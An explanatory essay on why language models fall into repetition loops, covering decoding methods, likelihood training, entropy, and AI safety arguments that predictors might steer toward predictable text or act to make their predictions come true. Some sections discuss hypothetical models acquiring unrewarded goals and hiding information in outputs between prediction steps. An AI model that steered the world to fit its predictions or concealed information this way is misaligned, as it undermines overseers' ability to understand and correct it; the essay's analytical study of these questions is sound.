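# Repetition loops in language models: a preference for predictable text or an artifact of training and decoding?

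## How language models produce text and what a repetition loop is

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. To generate text, another program picks one of those words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sometimes the output enters a repetition loop, in which the same word, sentence or passage repeats until the text reaches a length limit or a user stops it.

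Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, opens its tutorial *How to generate text* (2020) with a typical repetition loop. The code gives GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the words "I enjoy walking with my cute dog" and always picks the most probable continuation. GPT-2 continues with "but I'm not sure if I'll ever be able to walk with my dog", repeats this without the "but", and has just begun a third copy when it reaches the length limit.

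Developers train language models to predict text, and the next line of a repetition loop is among the easiest text to predict. Some readers therefore suspect that a looping model is steering toward text it can easily predict. The alternative explanation is that loops are a by-product of imperfect training and of the procedure that picks the words.

GPT-2 is old and small, but newer models loop too. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of them, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, received a contest problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. It began sensibly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair of letters, and finally repeated one statement of that fact without ever moving on. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if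 some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) appears at least 20 times. Any such cutoff is a convention, and this one catches the end of the letter-pairing example but would miss a model that kept repeating the same idea in different words.

### Prediction and training

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. This gives probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

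Language models are trained on existing text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is almost zero when that probability is near one and grows large as it approaches zero. The average penalty over the text is called the log loss, and adjusting the network's weights step by step to reduce it is called likelihood training.

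During training, the model's predictions never change the text, which matters for understanding loops. Suppose the passage reads "So long and thanks for all", and early in training the model gives "the" a higher probability than "all". The program records the penalty, puts "all" in place anyway and goes on to the next position. The standard name for this is teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). A prediction at one position cannot make the next word easier to predict, because the human author's text is already in place.

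Generation works differently, since each chosen token becomes part of the input. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that debates about language models constantly run the two phases together. In their notation, slightly simplified, training maximizes the sum over positions of

log p(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where every r is a token of the real text. Generation instead draws each new token r̂ᵢ from

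p(· | r̂₁, …, r̂ᵢ₋₁),

where every r̂ is a token that came out of the model earlier. The hats are the whole difference, and they are enough to cause trouble. If a model errs on one token in a hundred, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is above 85 percent, and after the first error the model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the common term for this mismatch, exposure bias.

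The 85 percent figure for compounding errors is based on the assumption that training produced a good predictor that occasionally makes mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, teacher forcing fails to produce a good predictor in the first place. Either problem could lead a model into a loop without the model having any goal.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average surprisal of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

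If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, their surprisals are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If the probability is instead spread evenly over ten tokens, each has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, so the entropy is also 3.32 bits, about seven times as much. Low entropy means that the next token is nearly certain under the model's probabilities.

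Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, whereas log loss also depends on the real text. If real text followed the second token half of the time, the model with the 0.9/0.1 distribution would have an entropy of 0.47 bits but a log loss of about 1.74 bits, because it would be overconfident in the first token. Likelihood training minimizes log loss on real text, which is different from minimizing entropy. Where that text is hard to predict, a spread-out distribution has the lowest loss.

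### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the procedure that produces text from a model's next-token distributions by choosing tokens. It runs outside the network.

A small tree of words from Hugging Face illustrates the main decoding procedures. After "The", the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "car" 0.1. The most probable next word is "woman" (0.4) after "The nice" and "has" (0.9) after "The dog".

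Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. After "The", it picks "nice" and then "woman", a sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and compares the probabilities of the whole sequences. With two partial texts, it keeps both "nice" and "dog", then returns "The dog has", which has the higher probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, class both methods as approximate searches for the mode, the single most probable whole sequence, which can be repetitive.

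Sampling instead chooses each word at random. At temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, so out of a hundred runs, "The dog has" turns up in 36 on average, "The nice woman" in 20, and something about a car in 10. The decoding program divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising every probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 after rescaling. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

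Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token from them. With p at 0.8, "nice" and "dog" stay and "car" is discarded. After "The dog", the word "has" reaches the threshold alone, so it is always chosen.

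| Procedure | "nice" follows "The" | "dog" follows "The" | "car" follows "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |
| Beam search, two candidates, two words | never | always | never |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.8 | 56% | 44% | never |

The same model produced every row. Hugging Face's guide *Text generation strategies* states that changing the decoding strategy does not change any of the trained parameters.

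GPT-2 shows the same pattern with the dog prompt. Beam search with five candidates still repeats itself, now with a phrase about walking "with him again". Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the loop, but the text drifts to an unusual room and nights out with friends. At temperature 0.6, the text is about chewing on the dog or possibly eating it. Top-p sampling doesn't loop either, though its text ends with a yearning for a spacious screen. These are single short runs, so they don't show how often each result occurs. Still, Holtzman and colleagues show the same contrast with a larger version of GPT-2 and a prompt about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search keeps repeating the name of a Mexican university, while plain sampling produces gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They call both problems degeneration, so a repetition loop is one form of degeneration.

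They attribute the gibberish to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens in a real vocabulary. Each has a negligible probability, but their combined probability is large enough that plain sampling regularly picks an odd one, which then becomes context for everything after it. Users therefore want a temperature low enough to avoid nonsense and high enough to avoid loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers of reasoning models usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning.

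### Base models and post-training

GPT-2 is a base model, meaning its developers trained it only to predict existing text. The assistants most people use have gone through further training stages, called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two of them. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they take pairs of responses in which people have usually marked one as better, and use reinforcement learning or another reward-based method to train the model to produce responses like the better ones.

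Instruction tuning uses different texts but the same loss, and the responses are still written before training. The same is true of the usual form of distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one generated. OpenThinker-3 1.5B, the model that got stuck on sorted pairs, learned this way from the larger QwQ-32B.

In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for text it generates itself, so an early token can affect both the later tokens and the score of the whole response. In the objective that Welleck and colleagues describe, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model's distribution. This objective has no separate term for predictability, though the reward may favor it. An argument that relies on the training text being fixed therefore covers base models and instruction tuning, but not any reinforcement learning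 a company may have used on its assistant.

Post-training also changes what the probabilities mean. A base model's next-token distribution estimates how human text continues, so it can be checked against human text. There is no equally simple way to check the probabilities of a model trained to produce preferred responses. At temperature 1, the decoding program still uses the model's own probabilities, but they are no longer simply a forecast of what people write.

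### Where the repetition sits

Training data can be repetitive, a model's probabilities can favor repetition, and decoded text can repeat. People can easily see repetition in decoded text and draw conclusions about the training data or the probabilities without examining either.

Human text contains refrains, lists and boilerplate, so a model that assigns them probability in proportion to how often they occur is predicting correctly. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between repetition in the training corpus and repetition in the output. They also point out that reasoning models learn from chains of thought that frequently backtrack and recheck earlier steps, which creates many points where a loop can start.

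A researcher can inspect a model's probabilities without decoding by feeding it a phrase written several times and reading off the probability of one more copy. Holtzman and colleagues did this and found that the probability rises with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases. This effect is known as self-reinforcement.

Decoding can make a model's preference for repetition look much stronger than it is in the model's probabilities. Suppose that after every sentence, a model gives probability 0.4 to starting the same sentence again and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among a hundred other openings, and that every sentence, once begun, runs to its end. A new sentence is more likely than a repeat, but greedy decoding repeats the same sentence forever because each alternative has a probability of only 0.006. Sampling at temperature 1 produces ten repeats in a row about once in ten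 thousand tries. At temperature 0.5, the chance of each repeat rises from 40 to about 98 percent, and ten in a row occur in about four out of five tries.

If self-reinforcement raises the probability of another repeat to 0.99 after a few copies, sampling at temperature 1 will also add ten more copies nine times out of ten, and decoding is no longer the main cause. Hugging Face ends its tutorial by citing evidence that repetition comes from the model, particularly from how developers train it, rather than from decoding. Top-p sampling apparently produces repetition too. Stopping a loop by raising the temperature therefore doesn't explain what caused it.

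A model may give a repeated phrase a probability of 0.99 because its training texts made repetition likely in that context, or because it learned those texts badly. Neither means that the model has a goal of producing predictable text. For that, it would have to favor tokens because they make the text that follows easier to predict.

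## What steering toward predictable text would mean and who has proposed it

A formula makes the idea of steering precise. At some point in a text, let p(token) be the probability that the best possible prediction of human writing would give to a token. Let H(token) be the future entropy after that token, meaning the total expected uncertainty over the rest of the text if that token comes next. A model steers toward predictable text if its own next-token distribution, q, follows

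q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(−β × H(token)), with β > 0.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0 the model predicts human text. When β is positive, the model shifts probability toward tokens that make the rest of the text more predictable.

Suppose there are two possible tokens. Token A opens a new topic and has p = 0.6 and a future entropy of 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Token B starts a stock phrase and has p = 0.4 and a future entropy of 2 nats. With β = 0.1, A's weight is 0.6 × exp(−1), or 0.22, and B's is 0.4 × exp(−0.2), or 0.33. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 0.60 and A about 0.40, although human writers choose A more often.

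Greedy decoding from a model that only predicts human text does the opposite and picks A every time, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also favors A, raising its probability to 0.69. Neither procedure takes into account what comes after the token, so a loop under greedy decoding does not prove steering.

Beam search is harder to tell apart from steering because it compares whole sequences. Suppose A leads to about 22,000 equally likely continuations (10 nats) and B to about seven (2 nats). Each text that begins with A then has a probability of about 0.00003, compared with about 0.05 for each text that begins with B. The most probable text therefore begins with B, so a search for it can look like steering even if the model's probabilities perfectly match human writing.

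If developers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for low future entropy and penalize it for drifting away from p, the best distribution under that objective would also be q. A weaker penalty would mean a larger β. A proposed method for calibrating a model's entropy deliberately uses a formula of the same form. The formula describes only behavior, and a model might fit it because of a goal or a quirk in its training.

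### Arguments that a predictor might steer

In 2019, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described how a predictor could come to steer toward predictable text, in an argument he labeled as brainstorming. He imagined a system that has learned to fill in missing parts of files. Its developers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whichever material it names. Suppose the system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite tend to be confusing while articles about hematite tend to be clear. If the system judges each answer by how coherent the whole sequence would be, including the articles to come, the confusing articles make pyrite a worse answer. It then answers "hematite" partly because the articles that follow will be clearer.

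A commenter objected that this reasoning is inconsistent. If the answer "pyrite" is sure to lead to articles about pyrite, a consistent predictor should raise the probability it assigns to confusing articles and leave the probability of "pyrite" unchanged. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system built on rough heuristics could still make the mistake, as people often do.

Byrnes was unsure what such a system would steer toward. His top guess was inputs that are typical and highly probable under the system's own model. His second guess was unambiguous, low-entropy text, which he expected only if the system picks the single most likely story. If one answer could lead to any of 500 slightly different stories and another leads to exactly one, that one story can be the most probable even when the 500 together are likelier. Beam search picks B for the same reason. Byrnes acknowledged that this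 effect goes away if the system draws stories at random according to their probabilities.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, an organism reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its predictions and by acting on the world to make them come true. The paper counts a language model's outputs as actions. People publish its text, carry out its plans and pick up its ideas, and some of the results end up in later models' training data.

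That loop was open at the time. Developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and each generation's outputs mostly did not affect the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues list three ways developers could close the loop: leaving generated text in the training data, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and updating a model continuously while people use it. They expect that a closed loop could give models an unintended drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

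Although they count learning from the context as a minimal version of the closed loop, the drive they predict depends on feedback from a model's actions into later training, which changes the model's weights. A repetition loop happens within a single text, while the weights stay the same.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could safely use a model that only predicts. They assume that such a model does not "choose early outputs to make future predictions easier". They have to assume this because good predictions during training do not reveal what a network computes inside. One possibility they list is an agent that maximizes its predictive accuracy over a long horizon. Such an agent might accept poor accuracy at some steps to make later steps easier, which nearly matches the steering formula.

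### Whether anyone has cited loops as evidence

Neither Byrnes nor Kulveit and his co-authors mention repetition loops. A commenter discussing Byrnes's argument did bring up GPT-2's degenerate text, but as an example of what goes wrong when a program looks for the most probable text. The commenter added that sampling reduces the problem.

Pipis and colleagues come closest to describing a loop as a preference. They write that OpenThinker-3 1.5B shows a kind of "risk-aversion" in the problem about pairing letters, where under greedy decoding it keeps taking easy, circular steps instead of steps that would make progress. To check whether progress was possible, they cut the text off just before the final loop and used greedy decoding again to continue it with a larger model, QwQ-32B, which did make progress.

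Pipis and colleagues use "easy" to refer to the difficulty of the next reasoning step, and a model could avoid a hard step without regard for how predictable the following text will be. They also don't call every loop risk-aversion. On a problem about divisibility by 22, the same model kept moving forward but repeated the same mistake, and they treat this as a separate behavior. The inference from loops to steering seems to be an informal one that nobody has worked out in print.

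### The dark room

The suspicion that language models loop because they prefer predictable text resembles a much-debated objection in neuroscience. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to minimize surprise, in the sense of surprisal. Critics object that an animal could then do so by staying in a dark, unchanging room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

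Thornton, speaking as the information theorist, sees a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how varied the raw sensory data are, the principle predicts that animals will behave very stupidly. If it depends on how each animal interprets the data, one can explain any behavior by choosing the right interpretation, and the principle seems true by definition.

Friston takes the second option. The entropy of the sensory input alone, H(s), is low in a dark room, but he argues that the relevant quantity is the entropy relative to the agent's model of the world, H(s | m). An animal that expects a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave, much as someone who arrives for a football match is surprised to find the ground empty. Animals that evolved in caves stay in the dark because their models fit it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection in a book,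 and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives him the same answer.

A repetition loop resembles the dark room, but Friston's answer works less well for it. People seldom write the same sentence twice in a row, so the first copy is surprising to a good model of human text. This explains why a model would rarely enter a loop. Once a loop starts, however, self-reinforcement makes further copies more predictable. If a new sentence has an average surprisal of 40 nats, the first copy of an old one 5 nats, and each further copy 0.1 nats, then ten new sentences total 400 nats and ten copies about 6. A system that minimized its total surprise relative to its own model would therefore enter the loop and stay there.

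Animals have fixed expectations that keep them from staying in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* cites innate aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples. An animal in a dark room gets hungrier, and in Friston's terms its situation becomes more surprising the longer it stays. Nothing comparable builds up in a language model's context as it loops.

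All this shows what a language model would do if it minimized surprise, but not whether language models do so when they generate text. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) responds to the neuroscientist Romain Brette's complaint that researchers describe perception as a process that minimizes prediction error, and then ascribe the "goal" of minimizing error to the whole organism. A similar jump with language models would be to conclude, from the fact that training minimizes log loss on human text, that the trained model picks its words to keep its own surprise low.

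### The reply from fixed training text

The main reply to the steering hypothesis is that pretraining, the training on existing text that produces a base model, gives no reward for steering. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes between computing ahead, which pretraining does reward, and choosing tokens that make the future easier. (The ideas in the post are a human's, but GPT-4 wrote most of the wording.)

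Computing ahead helps a network predict text in two ways. It can improve the prediction of the next token, since predicting a strong chess player's next move may require working out the replies several moves later. It can also prepare results that the network will need later. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is almost certainly "is", yet models already retrieve facts such as the tower's location. Training encourages this because it also adjusts the computations at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. Preparing these results may make a network with limited capacity slightly worse at predicting the next token.

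The post reports informal experiments on this at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Researchers there blocked the path by which later errors adjust earlier computations, in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model lost very little accuracy, and larger models lost more. The researchers had no numbers to share and warned against treating the result as strong evidence.

Favoring tokens because they make later text easier to predict, however, raises the pretraining loss, as the example with A and B shows. Suppose a model gives A and B their true probabilities and predicts the rest of the text as well as possible. Its average loss on human text is 0.67 nats at this position and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 nats for everything after it. If the model steers with β = 0.1, its average loss at this position rises by 0.08 nats to 0.75. Its loss on the rest is still 6.8 nats,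 because the human author has already chosen between A and B. If the steering model generated the text itself, the average future entropy would fall from 6.8 to 5.2 nats, but the pretraining loss doesn't include that text.

In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld makes the same point with a small model that reads x, predicts z₁ and then predicts z₂. In the training data, z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and depends on x in complicated ways when z₁ is 1. Predicting z₁ = 0 more often would make z₂ easier to predict if the second part of the model received that prediction. In training, the second part receives the true z₁, so the first part gains nothing by predicting 0 more often.

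Oesterheld's other example is about passing on hidden information. Let z₁ be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89, and suppose the second part of the model is too small to compute 89 from scratch. The first part could output 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, and the second part would only have to add 55 and 34. Training eliminates this trick too, because the odd decimals make the first prediction less accurate and the second part receives the true z₁ instead. Oesterheld notes that the result for the model as a whole depends on this. If training passed on the predicted z₁, it could push the component that both predictions share to shape the first output in ways that improve the second.

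Pretraining does little to prevent loops because errors that build up only during generation don't affect the training loss. A model can therefore loop even if training never rewarded looping.

### Where the reply stops

The reply is about what training rewards, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges that a trained network may still acquire goals that its training did not reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this could happen. People plan ahead, so a network that predicts them well probably needs some machinery for planning, and further training could repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. They think this is especially likely with reinforcement learning, and they note that pretraining alone gives no direct incentive for it. Steering toward predictable text is therefore possible, but predictable text is only one of a great many unrewarded goals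 a network could acquire.

The premise is also weaker if some of the training data came from earlier versions of a model, because the data is then not fully independent of what such models output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says the effect of this is unclear, both in theory and in practice.

The premise doesn't hold in reinforcement learning, which scores text the model itself generates. Even so, training would encourage predictable text only if such text earned more reward. When the reward is for correct answers, predictable text helps only if it leads to correct answers more often, and an endless loop never reaches an answer. Researchers have also trained models with low entropy as the reward, and those models would be expected to steer toward predictable text.

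### What would make it a goal

Even a model that fits the steering formula might do so by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. Roughly, agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Suppose repetition stopped making the coming text predictable, and the model could detect the change. A model that repeated itself for the sake of predictability should then stop, while one that did so out of habit would continue.

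*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to measure a related idea. The method starts with a utility function, which assigns scores to outcomes. For each average score a system could attain, the method finds the most random behavior that attains that score. It then measures how accurately the best match among these behaviors predicts what the system does. Intuitively, the better the match, the less likely the system's score is an accident.

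If lower future entropy means a higher score, the most random way to choose a single token for a given average score is to weight each option by exp(−β × H), which is the steering formula without p. For a language model, the formula must include p so that reproducing the refrains and boilerplate of human writing at their usual rate does not count as steering.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there may be no answer to whether a looping model "really" has a goal. Researchers could still check the steering hypothesis's claims about probabilities and responses to interventions.

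### Five predictions

If a model steers toward predictable text, it should still do so at temperature 1, because the steering is in the model's own probabilities. In the example, the model would continue with B in 60 of 100 texts, while human writers would use it in 40. If a model loops under greedy decoding but not at temperature 1, decoding is the better explanation. But a loop that persists at temperature 1 is weak evidence for steering, because strong self-reinforcement can also sustain it.

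The model should also accept a less probable continuation when the text after it is more predictable, so it should choose B more often than human writers do. To test this, a researcher needs an estimate of p, perhaps from many human continuations of the same text. Under the formula, the logarithm of q/p should fall by β for every extra nat of future entropy. In the example, it is about −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B. The difference of 0.8 equals β, which is 0.1, times the 8-nat difference in future entropy.

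An artifact could produce a similar pattern. If a model overrates words it has just read, it will also overrate tokens with low future entropy, because repeated text is predictable. Predictable text that does not repeat, such as a famous quotation or a count from one to a hundred, would help distinguish the two explanations. The end-of-text token would also help, because it leaves no future entropy, so a model that steers toward predictable text should stop too early at least as readily as it starts to loop. Once the model is looping, though, stopping would reduce future entropy very little, because the loop is already almost perfectly predictable.

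A third prediction is that, averaged over whole texts, a steering model's entropy on its own text should be lower than its log loss on human text. In the example, the steering model's entropy is about 5.9 nats, counting the choice between A and B and everything after it, and its log loss on human text is about 7.6 nats. An accurate predictor that does not steer would have 7.5 nats for both. Overconfidence alone would also put a model's entropy below its log loss, so this result would not establish steering. Entropy above log loss would be evidence against strong steering, but accumulated errors could raise entropy and hide a weak tendency to steer.

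A model that steers toward predictable text should be able to return to it in different ways after a disturbance. If a researcher interrupts a loop with an unrelated sentence and the model goes back to the old phrase, copying explains it, since the old copies are still in the context. If the decoding program then bans that phrase, a steering model should produce some other predictable text, such as a numbered list, a familiar prayer or an early ending. Repeating a different phrase would be weaker evidence of steering, because a general tendency to copy would have the same result.

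The fifth prediction applies the causal test by asking whether the model would act differently if repetition stopped making the text predictable. A researcher could have a program insert random words after every repeated sentence, so that repeating leads to less predictable text than moving on. A steering model that had learned this from the context or from further training under the new rule should repeat itself less. But the random words would also break up the repetitive pattern, which alone could make another copy less likely. A fair comparison therefore needs a second condition in which the program inserts the same number of random words regardless of what the model writes.

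Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for assistants. A researcher tells the model that people will try to carry out whatever it says, and asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The researcher then asks again, but tells the model that people will ignore the answer. If the model favors simple experiments only when people will act on its answer, that would suggest it is making its own predictions come true. An ordinary artifact of training or decoding probably wouldn't produce that difference, but a model imitating a person who wants to be proved right might.

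## Mathematical explanations of repetition

A decoding program can produce repetitive output even from a source that cannot steer toward predictable text. For example, a coin might land heads 60 percent of the time. The flips are independent, so no flip makes later ones easier to predict, and the steering formula gives heads a probability of 0.6 for every value of β. But the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, so a program that searches for the most probable sequence will output only heads.

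### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the probability of 100 heads in 100 flips is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on decoding and fine-tuning, puts the chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads at about 97 percent.

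The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of 0.74 bits per flip, while the coin's entropy is 0.97. Information theorists call a sequence typical if its surprisal is close to the entropy, and sampling almost always produces typical sequences. Greedy decoding, which picks heads every time, and exact search for the most probable sequence (the mode) both produce all heads instead, so the monotony comes entirely from the decoding method.

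Bell, Mudireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that as a language model generates a longer text, the average surprisal of its tokens converges to the average entropy of the distributions they were sampled from. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore does not systematically favor unusually probable text. It can still produce a loop, though. If the model gives every token in the next copy of a repeated passage a probability of 0.99, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, as the result allows.

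Readers seem to prefer text with a typical amount of surprisal. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories, generated them with several decoding procedures and asked people to rate their fluency and naturalness. The total surprisal of human-written stories and of the best-rated generated ones clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to have much less surprisal. Meister and colleagues treat the connection to typical sequences as an analogy, because the formal definition requires stable long-run statistics that most language models are not guaranteed to have.

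The coin's most probable sequence is repetitive only because heads is the most likely outcome of every flip. In language, the most likely next word keeps changing. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast", where each position has one common word with a probability of 10 percent and 90 rare words with 1 percent each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words, although about 66 percent of sentences contain none of them. That sentence is bland but not repetitive. So the gap between probable and typical text explains why maximizing probability produces dull writing, but it doesn't explain loops by itself.

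### A little noise in the training data

When the most probable output of a model is bad, researchers have usually blamed the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a degenerate mode if its training data contain a little low-entropy noise, meaning bad examples that are nearly all alike. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is another name for decoding that looks for the mode.)

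Suppose there are N equally likely good texts, and with probability ε the data contain one of M equally likely bad texts instead. Each good text then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad text is the mode whenever

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M).

If there are ten bad texts and a short sentence has 20 good translations, noise must make up more than a third of the data before each bad text is more likely than any single good translation. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, the same ten bad texts lower that threshold to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data.

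The same arithmetic applies to loops. Suppose one in a million training texts is the same string, a single sentence repeated over and over. A typical text of 100 tokens, at 3 bits of surprisal per token, has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. The repeated string has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, so it is about 2²⁸⁰ times as probable. Even a typical text of seven tokens is less probable than the string. Sampling from a perfect model would produce the string about once in a million tries, but a search for the most probable text would rank it above every typical text.

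Real training data contain noise of this kind. Europarl is a collection of European Parliament proceedings that many developers have used to train translation systems. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that in about 0.39 percent of Europarl's 1.9 million German-English pairs, the German text has an empty English translation. That is roughly 2⁻⁸, so once a sentence gives the translator more than about eight two-way choices, the empty text is more probable than any single good translation. The thesis also cites an experiment that added "translations" that were copies of the source sentence. When 10 percent of the training pairs were copies, accuracy fell by more than half under every decoding method tested except greedy decoding.

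In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found the exact modes of a translation model, meaning the most probable translation of each sentence. An exhaustive search was feasible because adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the search could drop any partial text that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences, which Stahlberg and Byrne called a serious error in the model.

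Yoshida and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a wider range of models, including Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Inputs for which the mode is empty |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories | writing the last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | answering prompts | 70.7% |
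| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | answering prompts | 16% |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | answering prompts | 7.7% |

LLaMA-7B gives the empty answer a probability of about one in 9,000 on average (a geometric mean), so sampling would rarely produce it. The results also fit the contamination argument in another way. As source sentences get longer, the translation model gives the empty text a lower probability, but the empty text is more often the most probable output, because the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of the empty one shrinks.

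Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because the story model was trained on much cleaner data. Yoshida and colleagues attribute its empty endings to model error.

Many of these modes are empty, and LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes often repeat the prompt, but Yoshida and colleagues don't report endless loops among the modes. When they looked for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the mode is empty, but it is only about five times as probable as the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

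Twelve-token sequences are too short to show much looping. *Making the Most of your Model*, a thesis, raises the possibility that its own most probable 20,000-word translation would be one word repeated 20,000 times. Whether the most probable long sequences really look like that depends on how quickly the word's surprisal falls with each repetition.

### Repetition as inference

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured self-reinforcement by feeding a model the same sentence 100 times. The effect may be a sound inference from unusual evidence. Suppose one text in a million is a loop and the rest are ordinary. The probability that the next sentence exactly copies the last is 0.001 in an ordinary text and 0.99 in a loop. By Bayes' rule, each exact repeat then multiplies the odds that the text is a loop by 0.99/0.001, or 990.

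| Exact repeats so far | Probability that the text is a loop | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

To behave like this, a network only has to have learned that text which has repeated several times tends to keep repeating. It does not need to represent the two possibilities explicitly.

Whether a human writer would stop is the wrong standard for predicting what follows repeated text, because a human writer would probably not have written the first three copies. Another copy can also be the most likely continuation at every point in a loop that is certain to end. For example, if each copy has a 0.99 chance of leading to one more, the loop eventually stops, after 99 further copies on average.

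On this account, the model gives the next copy a high probability because the preceding text makes another copy likely. Repetition also makes the rest of the text easier to predict, but that does not affect the model's choice.

The table also shows that inference alone can explain why a loop continues once it has begun, but not why a model would enter loops more often than human writers do. Three repeats in a row have a probability of 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.49, or about one in a million, which is how often loops occur in the training data. Sampling from a perfect predictor at temperature 1 would therefore produce loops no more often than they occur in that data. If a model does enter loops more often, an error or the decoding procedure must be responsible.

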